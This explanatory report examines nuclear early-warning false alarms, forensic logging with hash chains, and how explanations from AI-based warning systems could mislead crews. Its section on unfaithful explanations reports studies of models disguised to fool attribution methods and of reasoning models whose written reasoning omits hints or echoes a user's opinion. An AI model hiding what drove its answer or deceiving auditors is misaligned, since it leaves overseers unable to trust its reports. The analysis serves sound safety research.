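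By August, NORAD's parent command and a team of outside experts were "all but convinced" that the chip was to blame, according to another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980). But they still did not know what had physically gone wrong inside it. U.S. Pacific Command's history for 1980 states that the chip "simply wore out", a more definite explanation than the evidence supports.

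The evidence for the fault's location was better. Brown noted that the sensors and NORAD's main computer had never indicated an attack, so the error must have arisen after the main computer. NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* adds that the computers had been in the same configuration for all three alarms. Nobody seems to have suspected sabotage, but the investigators would have struggled to rule it out, because they could not explain how the chip had failed or make it fail again.

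### Repairs that did not need the cause

Brown's August memorandum named three contributors to the June alarms: the failed circuit, programs that did too little error checking, and the inability of NORAD's crew to see what it was sending out. An investigation that looked only at the circuit would have missed the other two. Brown thought that fixing any one of the three beforehand would have prevented the alarms or helped the crews resolve them sooner.

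NORAD's computers removed the simple error checks from a message as it passed through parts of the system, then calculated new ones. If a chip changed a 0 to a 2 in between, the computer would calculate the new check from the wrong number, and the receiving post would find that the message and its check matched.

NORAD changed its programs after June so that messages kept their error checks all the way through, but Brown warned that the same failure would still send out some false messages. The checks probably used simple parity, an extra bit that shows whether a message contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity catches one wrong bit but misses two, because a second error changes an odd count back to even, or an even count back to odd. Brown therefore delayed the main computer's return by another three months while programmers added cyclic redundancy codes, which catch most bursts of errors.

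This approach also covered undiscovered faults. The computer system contained 552 circuit boards broadly similar to the failed one, all of commercial rather than military quality, and NORAD could not replace them quickly.

Other corrections provided some of the evidence that the investigators had lacked. NORAD added programs that traced each message as it was prepared, and a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Monitors on the outgoing lines sounded an alarm whenever a warning message left. NORAD also began testing its lines with ordinary test messages instead of blank attack warnings, so a wrong digit could no longer turn a line check into a warning.

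The Air Force checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 circuits and corrected errors in both the wiring and the documents describing it. The document errors matter to an investigator because a system rebuilt from those documents would have differed slightly from the real one.

The most expensive correction was a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million according to GAO. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but was refused for lack of funds. The new facility began work in September 1980 and let engineers test software without the risk of sending a simulated attack to the live screens. It was less useful for faults like the one in June, because a copy of the system doesn't contain the same failing chip.

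GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), a summary of testimony to Congress, reported that NORAD had dealt with the known problems but that false events had continued.

### What to record

Each gap in these investigations suggests something a forensic log should contain. The last two rows of this table apply only to learned systems, whose errors are hard to replay and trace.

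| What to record | What it lets investigators do | Where they lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with each sensor's condition and field of view | Check whether there was anything to detect | The Soviet alarm of 1983 |
| Time from synchronised clocks | Put events in the right order | June 1980 |
| Every message, as sent and as received | Find the step at which the data changed | June 1980 |
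| Software, settings and wiring in use | Rebuild the system and find unauthorised changes | The wiring documents of 1980 |
| Operators' actions and spoken orders | Separate human error from computer error | November 1979 and March 1980 |
| Minor errors that caused no alarm | Recognise a fault that has happened before | All errors before June 1980 |
| The model's version, exact inputs and intermediate outputs | Repeat the error and see which data produced it | No public case in a warning system |
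| The source, labels and changes of the training data | Find bad examples and who supplied them | No public case in a warning system |

The clocks matter because investigators need the order of events to tell causes from effects. If a message takes half a second to travel and the sender's clock is two seconds fast, the log will show the message arriving a second and a half before it was sent. Accounts of the 6 June alarm differ by much more than that. Hart and Goldwater put its start at 3:38 p.m. in Washington, which is 19:38 Greenwich time, while NORAD's talking paper gives 19:49. If the paper used Greenwich time, the two sources differ by eleven minutes on the start of an alarm that lasted seventeen minutes.

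It is just as important that the log contain a copy of each message from every point where equipment handles it, including before and after each computer. Without copies from both the sending and receiving ends, investigators cannot tell what happened on the line or whether an error at the receiving end came from elsewhere.

The American system had some of this record-keeping by 2011. Hayes quotes a Strategic Command instruction, SI 534-16, that requires the communications processor to track messages and keep a journal of them. The system also sends the same data along a fast path and a slower, more durable one, then deletes the duplicate when it arrives. Investigators would want both copies, because a difference between them could show that something had altered the data on one path.

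The log should include minor errors because a pattern may appear only over months. Without records from before June 1980, nobody could check whether any earlier errors had also involved stray 2s.

If a warning system uses a large neural network, saving every number it calculates would be impractical. If the software allows exact replay, engineers can save the model and its inputs and recalculate the rest. A few intermediate outputs, such as the separate assessments of the satellite and radar data, are still worth saving as they occur, because engineers can compare them with the replay. If they differ, the replay has not recreated what happened.

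#### Running the record again

A replay should start with an uneventful hour. If the test system cannot reproduce the outputs of normal operation, its failure to reproduce an error proves very little. Once it passes that test, engineers can run the recorded inputs on both the original machine, disconnected from the live network, and a separate one:

| Result | Most likely explanations |
|---|---|
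| Both machines repeat the error | Faulty software or settings, or inputs that were already false or misleading |
| Only the original machine repeats it | A lasting hardware fault, or an unauthorised change to that machine |
| Neither machine repeats it | A passing hardware fault, an input that nobody recorded, or interference with the live system |

The last row describes the position that the investigators of the November 1979 incident had reached. It is the most frustrating because it leaves both innocent and hostile explanations open, so replay has to be combined with the copies of messages made at each step.

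### How to show that nobody has changed the log

An intruder who can put false missiles on a screen may also be able to edit the log. Investigators therefore need a way to detect changes, and the usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, called its fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint is calculated from both the current entry and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on every earlier entry.

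A toy version shows how this works. Start with the number 5. For each entry, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number of missiles in the message, divide by 101 and keep the remainder:

| Entry | Missiles in message | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 × 5 + 0 = 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 × 35 + 2 = 247 | 45 |
| 3 | 200 | 7 × 45 + 200 = 515 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 × 10 + 0 = 70 | 70 |

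Suppose somebody later changes the 2 in the second entry to a 0 to hide the first sign of trouble. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets a fingerprint of 43 for that entry instead of 45. The third and fourth fingerprints become 97 and 73 instead of 10 and 70, so checking the last fingerprint alone is enough to detect the change.

In the toy version, it is easy to change an entry without detection. Changing the 2 to 103 leaves every fingerprint the same, because 103 is 101 more than 2. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same fingerprint.

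An intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recalculate every fingerprint after it, even if the hash function is strong. The latest fingerprint therefore has to be stored somewhere the intruder can't reach. If NORAD sent one to the Pentagon and to Canada every minute, an intruder could rewrite at most the last minute of entries without leaving a mismatch.

#### What the chain cannot prove

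A hash chain can show that an entry has not changed since it was logged, but not that the entry was true. If a faulty chip turned a 0 into a 200 before the message reached the recorder, the log would preserve the 200, just as it would preserve a forged satellite signal. The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged, though numbering messages at their source would help expose gaps.

A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because a failing disk can also alter an entry. Comparing several copies would show which one had changed and what the entry used to contain. Randomly scattered wrong bits would suggest a bad disk, whereas a clean change to a single missile count would be much more suspicious.

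### Storage, volume and secrecy

The copies help only if no single failure or intruder can reach them all, so they need separate buildings, power supplies and administrators. Data should flow to the recorder through a one-way link, so nobody can use the recorder to get into the warning system. GAO reported in September 1985 that NORAD's command centre would not have an uninterruptible power supply until that November. A power failure before then could have stopped a recorder on the same supply as the computers, just when investigators most needed its data.

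Raw sensor data take up far more space than messages. A hypothetical satellite sensor producing 100 megabytes a second would fill 8.6 terabytes a day, or about 3,150 a year. A thousand one-kilobyte messages a second would need 1% of that space. A government could afford to store either, but it might keep all the messages permanently and overwrite the raw data after a few months unless something unusual had happened.

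It is hard to decide which readings count as odd. The six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 was the first sign of the fault that caused the next two false alarms, though it seemed trivial. The system should therefore save the data surrounding any false reading, however brief. Training data need to be kept even longer, for as long as the model is in use, because somebody could have planted a bad example years before it caused an error.

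Secrecy is a harder problem than storage. A complete log would show what the sensors can detect, where they are blind and which inputs fool the software, so it would be very useful to anyone planning a deception. But secrecy also delays outside scrutiny. In January 2025, more than 44 years after the alarms, the US government declassified Assistant Secretary of Defense Gerald Dinneen's memorandum of 14 June 1980 on the efforts to correct the problem, but still withheld parts of the text. In 2012, the National Security Archive wrote that the review board's full report on the November 1979 incident was still awaiting a decision on its release.

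One compromise is a review by outsiders with security clearance. A team of computer experts under Bob Evans reviewed NORAD's system on 11 and 12 June 1980, less than a week after the last alarm. Another is to keep the log as a hash chain. A government could give the latest fingerprint to an ally or a court without revealing the log, then open the log years later and show that nobody had altered it since. Each entry would need a secret random number, because an outsider could otherwise guess a simple entry, such as a missile count, and check the guess against the fingerprint.

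### Two alarms with the record in hand

With a log like this, investigators of the 3 June alarm could have compared the messages entering and leaving the faulty device. The main computer's output would have contained zeros where the device's output contained 2s. That comparison would have located the fault within minutes, whereas NORAD needed several days and another alert. NORAD also sent the same line-check messages to Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, so a recording there would have given investigators another copy to compare.

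Investigators would next check whether anyone had changed the device's software or settings. If the program matched the approved copy and the operators' log showed nothing unusual, a hardware fault would become much more likely. A record of the stray 2s on 28 May would strengthen the case, since the same error had occurred six days earlier in the same configuration. Engineers might also have used measurements of temperature and voltage to work out how to make the chip fail again.

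Engineers would still have needed the chip itself and a record of where it came from, because the log would not have shown what happened inside the chip or ruled out tampering before installation. A tampered-with chip could have sent the same messages as a failing one.

In the hypothetical case of the learned system that mistook a sunlit cloud for a missile and reported 97% confidence, investigators first check the hash chain, then replay the recorded data through the same version of the model and get 97% again. The raw satellite data match what the model received, so nothing altered them on the way. The intermediate outputs show that the satellite data alone produced the high score and that the radar detected nothing.

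If a warning model mistook sunlit clouds for missiles, the training history would be the most useful part of the log. If it showed that the model had learned from very few clouds lit at that angle, distribution shift would be the likely cause. If it showed that one contractor had labelled 40 reflections as missiles in a single week, bad labels would be more likely. The log would identify the contractor and the date, but it would not show whether the mislabelling was deliberate. A well-hidden backdoor could leave even less evidence, perhaps only the input that triggered it.

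### The double flash of 1979

A dispute that began in the same autumn as the NORAD alarms shows that good records don't guarantee agreement. On 22 September 1979, two light sensors on the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The satellite was there to look for double flashes because a nuclear explosion in the air produces them. The explosion flashes very briefly, dims while its shock wave hides the fireball, then brightens again for longer.

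*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) published the findings of the first scientists to examine the signals, a CIA-sponsored panel that reported in October 1979. The panel thought the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. In mid-1980 a White House panel couldn't rule out an explosion, but thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight.

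The White House panel had three reasons. It had found no persuasive evidence from other sources, earlier Vela signals with innocent causes had shared some features of an explosion, and the September signal had discrepancies not seen in signals from known explosions. The main discrepancy was that the two sensors gave inconsistent readings of the second pulse's brightness.

Because the signals survived, Wright and De Geer could reanalyse the double flash nearly forty years later in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), using newer research on space dust and very high-speed impacts. According to the Space.com article *The Vela Incident*, they judged it "consistent with a nuclear explosion". They attributed the mismatch to an ageing satellite with an abnormal background signal, and objected that the White House panel had never presented a model of its meteoroid explanation. Because the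 dispute depended partly on the condition of the sensors that day, a log should include regular checks of each sensor as well as its readings.

The fact that the other satellites detected nothing is harder to interpret, and nobody could have weighed it without a record of each satellite's field of view. A meteoroid that hit one satellite would leave the others with nothing to detect. They would also miss an explosion, but only if it happened outside all their fields of view. A member of the White House panel explained in notes held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive (2019) that analysts had arrived at the South Atlantic this way, because the other satellites' coverage ruled out everywhere else.

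Evidence other than the satellite data has since strengthened the case for an explosion. De Geer and Wright (2018) argued that radioactive iodine in Australian sheep and reports of underwater sound were consistent with a small nuclear test. But some of the sound data remained classified, so De Geer and Wright had to rely partly on letters and reports describing them. Better access to the sound data might narrow the disagreement more than another analysis of the flash.

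### Flight recorders and rules for AI

Hartinger's comparison with an aircraft accident board is good, except that aviation investigators usually have a flight recorder. Newer American airliners must record at least 88 kinds of measurement and keep the last 25 hours, in a case built to survive a crash and a fire. Regulators specify the measurements in advance, so investigators don't depend on what an airline happened to save.

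A flight recorder built to a good specification can still lose the evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off after landing, and it recorded over the incident. Congress required 25-hour voice recorders later that year. A warning log that overwrites old data could lose an alarm in the same way if a busy crew had to save it. Petrov had no free hand for that kind of job in 1983.

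The comparison with flight recorders is weaker for deception, because their designers mainly had to protect them against fire, water and impact, not forgery. Airlines also fly thousands of similar aircraft, so investigators can compare a strange reading with many normal flights, whereas a country has only one nuclear warning system.

Rules for AI are much less detailed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the EU is introducing in stages, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Its most specific requirements are for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, which must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. These records would help investigators reconstruct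 a false match, but they don't have to include the model's intermediate outputs. Six months would also be too short for an investigation like NORAD's in 1979 if nobody noticed the error at once.

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a missile-warning model. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for auditable methods and data sources but don't list what a system must record. A defence ministry would therefore have to write record-keeping requirements into the purchase contract, because a contractor that has thrown away the training data can't recover them after a false alarm.

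## What would an explanation have to tell an operator within minutes?

The officer on watch has only minutes to decide how much to trust a machine-learning system that reports an attack. By Marsh's figures, three and a half to seven and a half minutes pass between the computers' output and the NORAD commander's assessment. In that time the crew would have to read and check an explanation while telephoning sensor sites and waiting for radar data.

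Besides the system's score, the officer needs to know:

- why the answer is "attack" and not "fault" or "deception"
- which sensors support that answer
- which sensors don't support it, and whether they could have detected anything yet
- whether the case resembles anything in the model's training data

The first item is the hardest, because a program trained to separate missiles from harmless objects has no category for deception.

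*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tested software that compares these causes in a simulation of oil wells. The software detected attacks after a median of 1.7 hours. Early evidence of an attack looked much like a worn instrument, and the software identified the cause correctly in only 42% of attacks when the alarm sounded. Six hours later, the figure was 73%.

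A screen that named only the most likely cause would have misled the operator about most attacks. Using the researchers' illustrative figures for harm, acting on that label alone did about twice as much harm as treating every alarm as an attack. An explanation should therefore show the probability of every cause, including unlikely ones.

### One launch report, explained five ways

Suppose that three minutes ago a satellite detected three bright heat sources over a missile field, during a political crisis. A learned system that uses satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports puts the probability of an attack at 90%. The radars show nothing. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

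Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. SHAP, the method Dahm and colleagues used on reactor data, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the score is 2% with no inputs, 60% with the satellite images alone, 10% with the intelligence alone and 90% with both, and the radar data make no difference. The images add 58 points if they come before the intelligence and 80 if they come after it, an average of 69. The intelligence adds 8 points if it comes before the images and 30 if it comes after them, an average of 19. The two averages add up to the full rise of 88 points.

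The officer would learn that about a fifth of the rise came from political tension, which they already knew about and might otherwise count twice. But the figures don't show whether the satellite's reading is correct. A missile, a sunlit cloud and a forged signal could all result in the same 69 points for the satellite. The figures also depend on what the software substitutes for a missing input, since an image of a dark, empty field would give a different starting score from one of a bright afternoon.

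Attribution can also highlight effects instead of the cause. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) gives an example from a water-treatment testbed, where an attacker fixed a tank's level sensor at a low reading and the tank overflowed. Instruments downstream then registered the overflow, although nobody had tampered with them. In a warning system, one false satellite message could change the predicted tracks, the impact points and the missile count, and attribution would mark all of them as important.

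A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the data that would have changed the answer. For the launch report, it might be "with the sun 10 degrees further from the satellite's line of sight, the score would be 12%". This gives the crew something to check, and in 1983 it would have pointed towards the right cause. But many changes can flip the same answer, and some are physically impossible. The software has to choose which to show, and a poor choice could send the crew after the wrong cause.

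Another method retrieves the most similar past cases. Agahi suggests comparing a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles. The display might show that seven of the ten closest recordings were reflections and three were test launches. It should also show how closely each one matches. If even the closest is a poor match, the signature is unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's 90% estimate means little.

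This method can retrieve only simulations of a nuclear attack, not real examples. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions. A deceiver might also imitate a past launch, which would make a close match misleading.

Uncertainty estimates are meant to indicate how far to trust the score. One way to produce them is to train several models separately and compare their scores. If four give 90% and the fifth gives 20%, the warning data probably contain something the models did not learn to score consistently. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a correct score than it seems.

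The estimates also tend to get worse when the officer most needs them. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods and found that all became less reliable as the data moved away from the training data, though groups of models stayed the most reliable. When Aljumaily and colleagues applied the oil-well software unchanged to a new simulated site with a warmer climate and noisier instruments, its accuracy score fell from about 0.82 to 0.15, and it raised false alarms about twenty times as often. Refitting the part that described normal operation to the new site restored its accuracy. Somebody has to know that conditions have changed before refitting the software, so a warning display should flag unfamiliar data separately from the score.

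The fifth option is a plain display of what each source shows:

| Source | Reading | Could it have detected a missile by now? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | Three bright heat sources | Yes | Working, with the sun near its line of sight |
| Second satellite | Nothing | Yes, if no cloud is in the way | Working |
| Radars | Nothing | No, not for at least three more minutes | Working, and tracking known satellites correctly |
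| Intelligence | A crisis, but no sign of launch preparations | Does not apply | Last report two hours old |

The third column matters most because without it, a crew could mistake the lack of radar detections for evidence against an attack. The lack of a detection from the second satellite is evidence against one, and together with the position of the sun it makes a reflection much more likely than the 90% score implies. None of this requires machine learning. The display still can't distinguish a reflection from a false signal that somebody has inserted into the first satellite's feed.

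### Explanations that misdescribe the model

A faithful explanation reflects what produced the model's output. People are poor judges of faithfulness because an explanation can look sensible and have little to do with the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The test replaced the classifiers' learned numbers with random ones. This erased what the classifiers had learned, so the highlighting should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but others still highlighted much the same areas. They were mostly tracing the outlines of objects, which looks convincing whatever the model is doing. On a satellite image, such a method might outline a bright cloud without showing whether the cloud had affected the score.

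Developers can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues built a model that judged criminal defendants by their race, and disguised it so that two popular attribution methods attributed its decisions to irrelevant features. A defence ministry that relied on a contractor's explanations to check the contractor's model could be deceived in the same way.

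Explanation methods that aren't designed to mislead also often miss a planted error. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for 36 attacks on the water-treatment testbed. The method's three highest-ranked signals included every attacked component in 13 cases and none in 14. Engineers with a day could work down a longer list, but a warning crew might have time to check only the first few entries.

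Language models raise a different problem because they can give reasons in fluent English that leave out what influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

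Two of Young's other results are more worrying for a command post. When the hint appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. A model that had read a commander's opinion might therefore repeat it as though it had drawn that conclusion from the sensor data. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers, which are what a busy officer would read.

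These figures are less exact than they look. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Some researchers argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it leaves things out. That is reasonable for an investigator who can compare thousands of transcripts, but an officer with only one can't tell what it omits.

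### Explanations that persuade without helping

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves the crew's decisions. Experiments with civilians suggest that it often doesn't.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

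The best evidence on the other side is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023), which reports five maze-solving studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since a highlighted phrase in a book review doesn't prove that the AI judged the review correctly. An operator can easily check an explanation like "the sun is near the satellite's line of sight", but not one like "the satellite contributed 69 points".

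Another remedy is to make people think before they see the system's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind on 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A warning centre that chose its displays based on crews' preferences could therefore end up with ones that do less to prevent overreliance.

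#### Cadets and aircraft

There is less evidence on military users. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

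In the easier trials with AI advice, whether good or bad, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but this made almost no difference to the public. A display that shows how well a model has performed under similar conditions may therefore be worth having, at least for trained users.

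Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they trust them too much. That conclusion is doubtful because the number of trials in the calculation matches the number of all easier trials with AI advice. The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

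The comparison has other limits. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Nobody received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software failed to flag it, as a warning crew might miss an attack.

Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as believing it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them.

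### Would more information overload the people deciding?

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) argues that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people remain formally in charge. Warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, and some will be false or lack context. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on cyber policy and nuclear weapons.

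Their evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike could end sooner. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

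The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. Most of that support was for the smaller strike, which seemed moderate next to the larger one.

This is good evidence that people can have accurate information and still judge badly, and that how options are arranged on a screen can change which one they choose. It is weaker evidence about overload. Participants had only a few facts to consider, no AI was involved, and they were deciding whether to attack, not whether a warning was real. They were also members of the public, and officers trained for this work might respond differently.

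The overload argument is still plausible, and it also applies to explanations, since five kinds of explanation for every launch report would give the crew five more things to read. Agahi similarly notes that more information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. But the single score, though the easiest display to read, doesn't show the disagreement between sensors that the crew most needs to see. A sensible compromise is to show the separate sensor readings immediately, then the strongest reason to doubt the system's answer, and the rest only on request.

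Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, goes further and proposes an algorithm that argues that an alert is false. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's worry that the present system leaves a decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". An opposing argument could help a frightened crew consider other causes. But an algorithm that always argues for a false alarm will also do so during a real attack, so only the specific evidence it finds, not the objection itself, can change the odds that the alert is false. Sankaran suggests training it on past false alerts, but the public record contains few serious ones, and they had very different causes.

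### Simpler models or plain displays

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of rules, instead of trying to explain complex ones. She argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it always matched, people could use the explanation and discard the model. One list of rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial program whose workings were secret.

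A readable rule for missile warning might require a heat source to last at least 60 seconds, move along a plausible path and be well away from the direction of reflected sunlight. An officer could see which condition had failed, and the explanation would be faithful because it would be the rule itself.

The oil-well simulation gives this view some support. Aljumaily and colleagues built twelve checks from known physics, for example that the flow from four wells should add up to the flow in the shared pipe. Adding a model that had learned the relationships from data improved the accuracy score by less than 0.01, while removing both sets of checks cut it from 0.82 to 0.58. But a complex learned program still turned the checks into a verdict, so only its inputs were easy to understand. Missiles also follow well-known physics, so such checks should be easier to write for them than for most uses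 of AI.

The main objection to simple models is that they may detect less. Rudin's best examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age. A satellite image is a grid of brightness values, and complex networks have been far more accurate at image recognition than short lists of rules. That difference in accuracy might matter for a dim missile seen through cloud, or for a gliding weapon that gives off much less heat than a burning rocket motor. A simple rule that ignored everything near the direction of reflected sunlight would have prevented the 1983 alarm, but would also have created a blind spot that an attacker could learn about.

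Operators may also overlook plain displays. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with none. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and some followed its advice even when fully reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

Simplicity doesn't ensure that people notice mistakes, either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers, but worse at noticing its large errors. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted participants.

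The two approaches can work together. A complex model could search for faint launches, and simple physical checks and separate sensor readings could help the crew decide whether to believe its detections. If the simple checks couldn't confirm a detection, the crew would see that it was unconfirmed instead of seeing a confident score.

### Requirements that an exercise could test

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. For missile warning, a ministry could write one as a set of tests, using simulated data on a system kept apart from the live network:

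| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crews find the cause more often and sooner | Plant faults and false data, and give only some crews the explanation | Those crews do no better, or take longer |
| Crews still recognise attacks | Mix in simulated attacks, some of which begin during a fault | Crews with the explanation dismiss more of them |
| The explanation does more than persuade | Give some crews an explanation from a different case | Their confidence rises as much as with the correct one |
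| The explanation reflects the model | Remove the input that it ranks first and run the model again | The score barely changes, although no other input carries the same information |
| The system flags unfamiliar data | Use a sensor or season missing from the training data | The display looks the same as usual |
| Crews can use it in time | Stop the clock after three and a half minutes | Crews can't say which sensors disagree |

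The first two tests should be used together, because a crew that blamed a fault every time would find every planted fault. The exercise should count a correct "I can't tell yet" separately from a wrong answer, because otherwise it would reward guessing.

Crews without the explanation should still have a good display of each sensor's reading. If they saw only a score, almost any explanation would look like an improvement, and the exercise wouldn't show whether the plain display would have helped just as much.

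A convincing result would take many trials. Suppose crews without the explanation identify half of the planted faults, and the ministry wants to know whether the explanation raises this to 70%. By the usual statistical formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 90 planted faults in each group. Ten crews per group could see nine faults each, but the test would need more than that because answers from the same crew are not independent. Detecting a rare but disastrous effect, such as one more missed attack in every hundred, would take thousands of trials.

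During exercises, crews also expect planted faults and look for them, whereas on an ordinary night they have seen hundreds of harmless readings in a row. Some trials should therefore come unannounced, in the middle of long, uneventful practice shifts.

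## What can be done while the cause is still unknown?

A crew that correctly judges it can't yet identify the cause of a warning still has to do something. A missile from Russia takes half an hour to arrive, but NORAD's engineers needed four days to trace the June 1980 errors to one small computer. They never worked out how test data had reached the live screens in November 1979. Procedures for the first few minutes therefore have to work whether the cause is a fault, sunlight or an intruder.

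### Steps that don't depend on the cause

The quickest step is to telephone someone who can see the original data. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon went on a special watch called Voice Tell. The fact sheet Brzezinski forwarded describes it as a secure telephone link running in parallel with the computers, so that one center could immediately tell the others to disregard a false display. Such a link helps against a failed chip and against an intruder who controls the computers but not the telephones.

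During the alarm of 6 June, NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, compared with 29 minutes three days earlier. The open line probably helped, but by then everyone also knew that the system was producing errors.

A telephone link is not enough to resolve an alarm if nobody knows which answer ends it. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced together the timeline of 3 June from several documents. By his account, NORAD reported no attack when Strategic Air Command first called, again about three minutes into the alarm, and again at about fifteen minutes. The posts still waited for the formal "no", and Podvig could not see how it differed from the earlier answers. He suggests that a checklist option for a display that operators neither trust nor understand might have helped. An officer could then have set the display aside without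 first explaining it.

Podvig also imagines a warning screen that shows an AI-generated picture instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle anything if NORAD didn't know how the software had produced the picture. The caller would do better to ask what the sensors show than whether NORAD agrees with the screen. Asking about the sensors doesn't help when the sensor is the source of the error, as it was for Petrov in 1983.

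An officer whose post has its own sensor feed can make the same check without a telephone call by comparing that feed with the processed data. If the two disagree, something has gone wrong between the sensor and the screen, and the officer has good reason to stop relying on the screen, even without knowing whether a faulty chip or a person is responsible.

A crew can also switch to a backup computer of a different design, which is likely to avoid the fault, whatever it is. At NORAD, looking for the cause interfered with keeping a reliable watch. NORAD switched computers only after its engineers had reproduced the error on the live system, which sent bomber crews running to their aircraft again.

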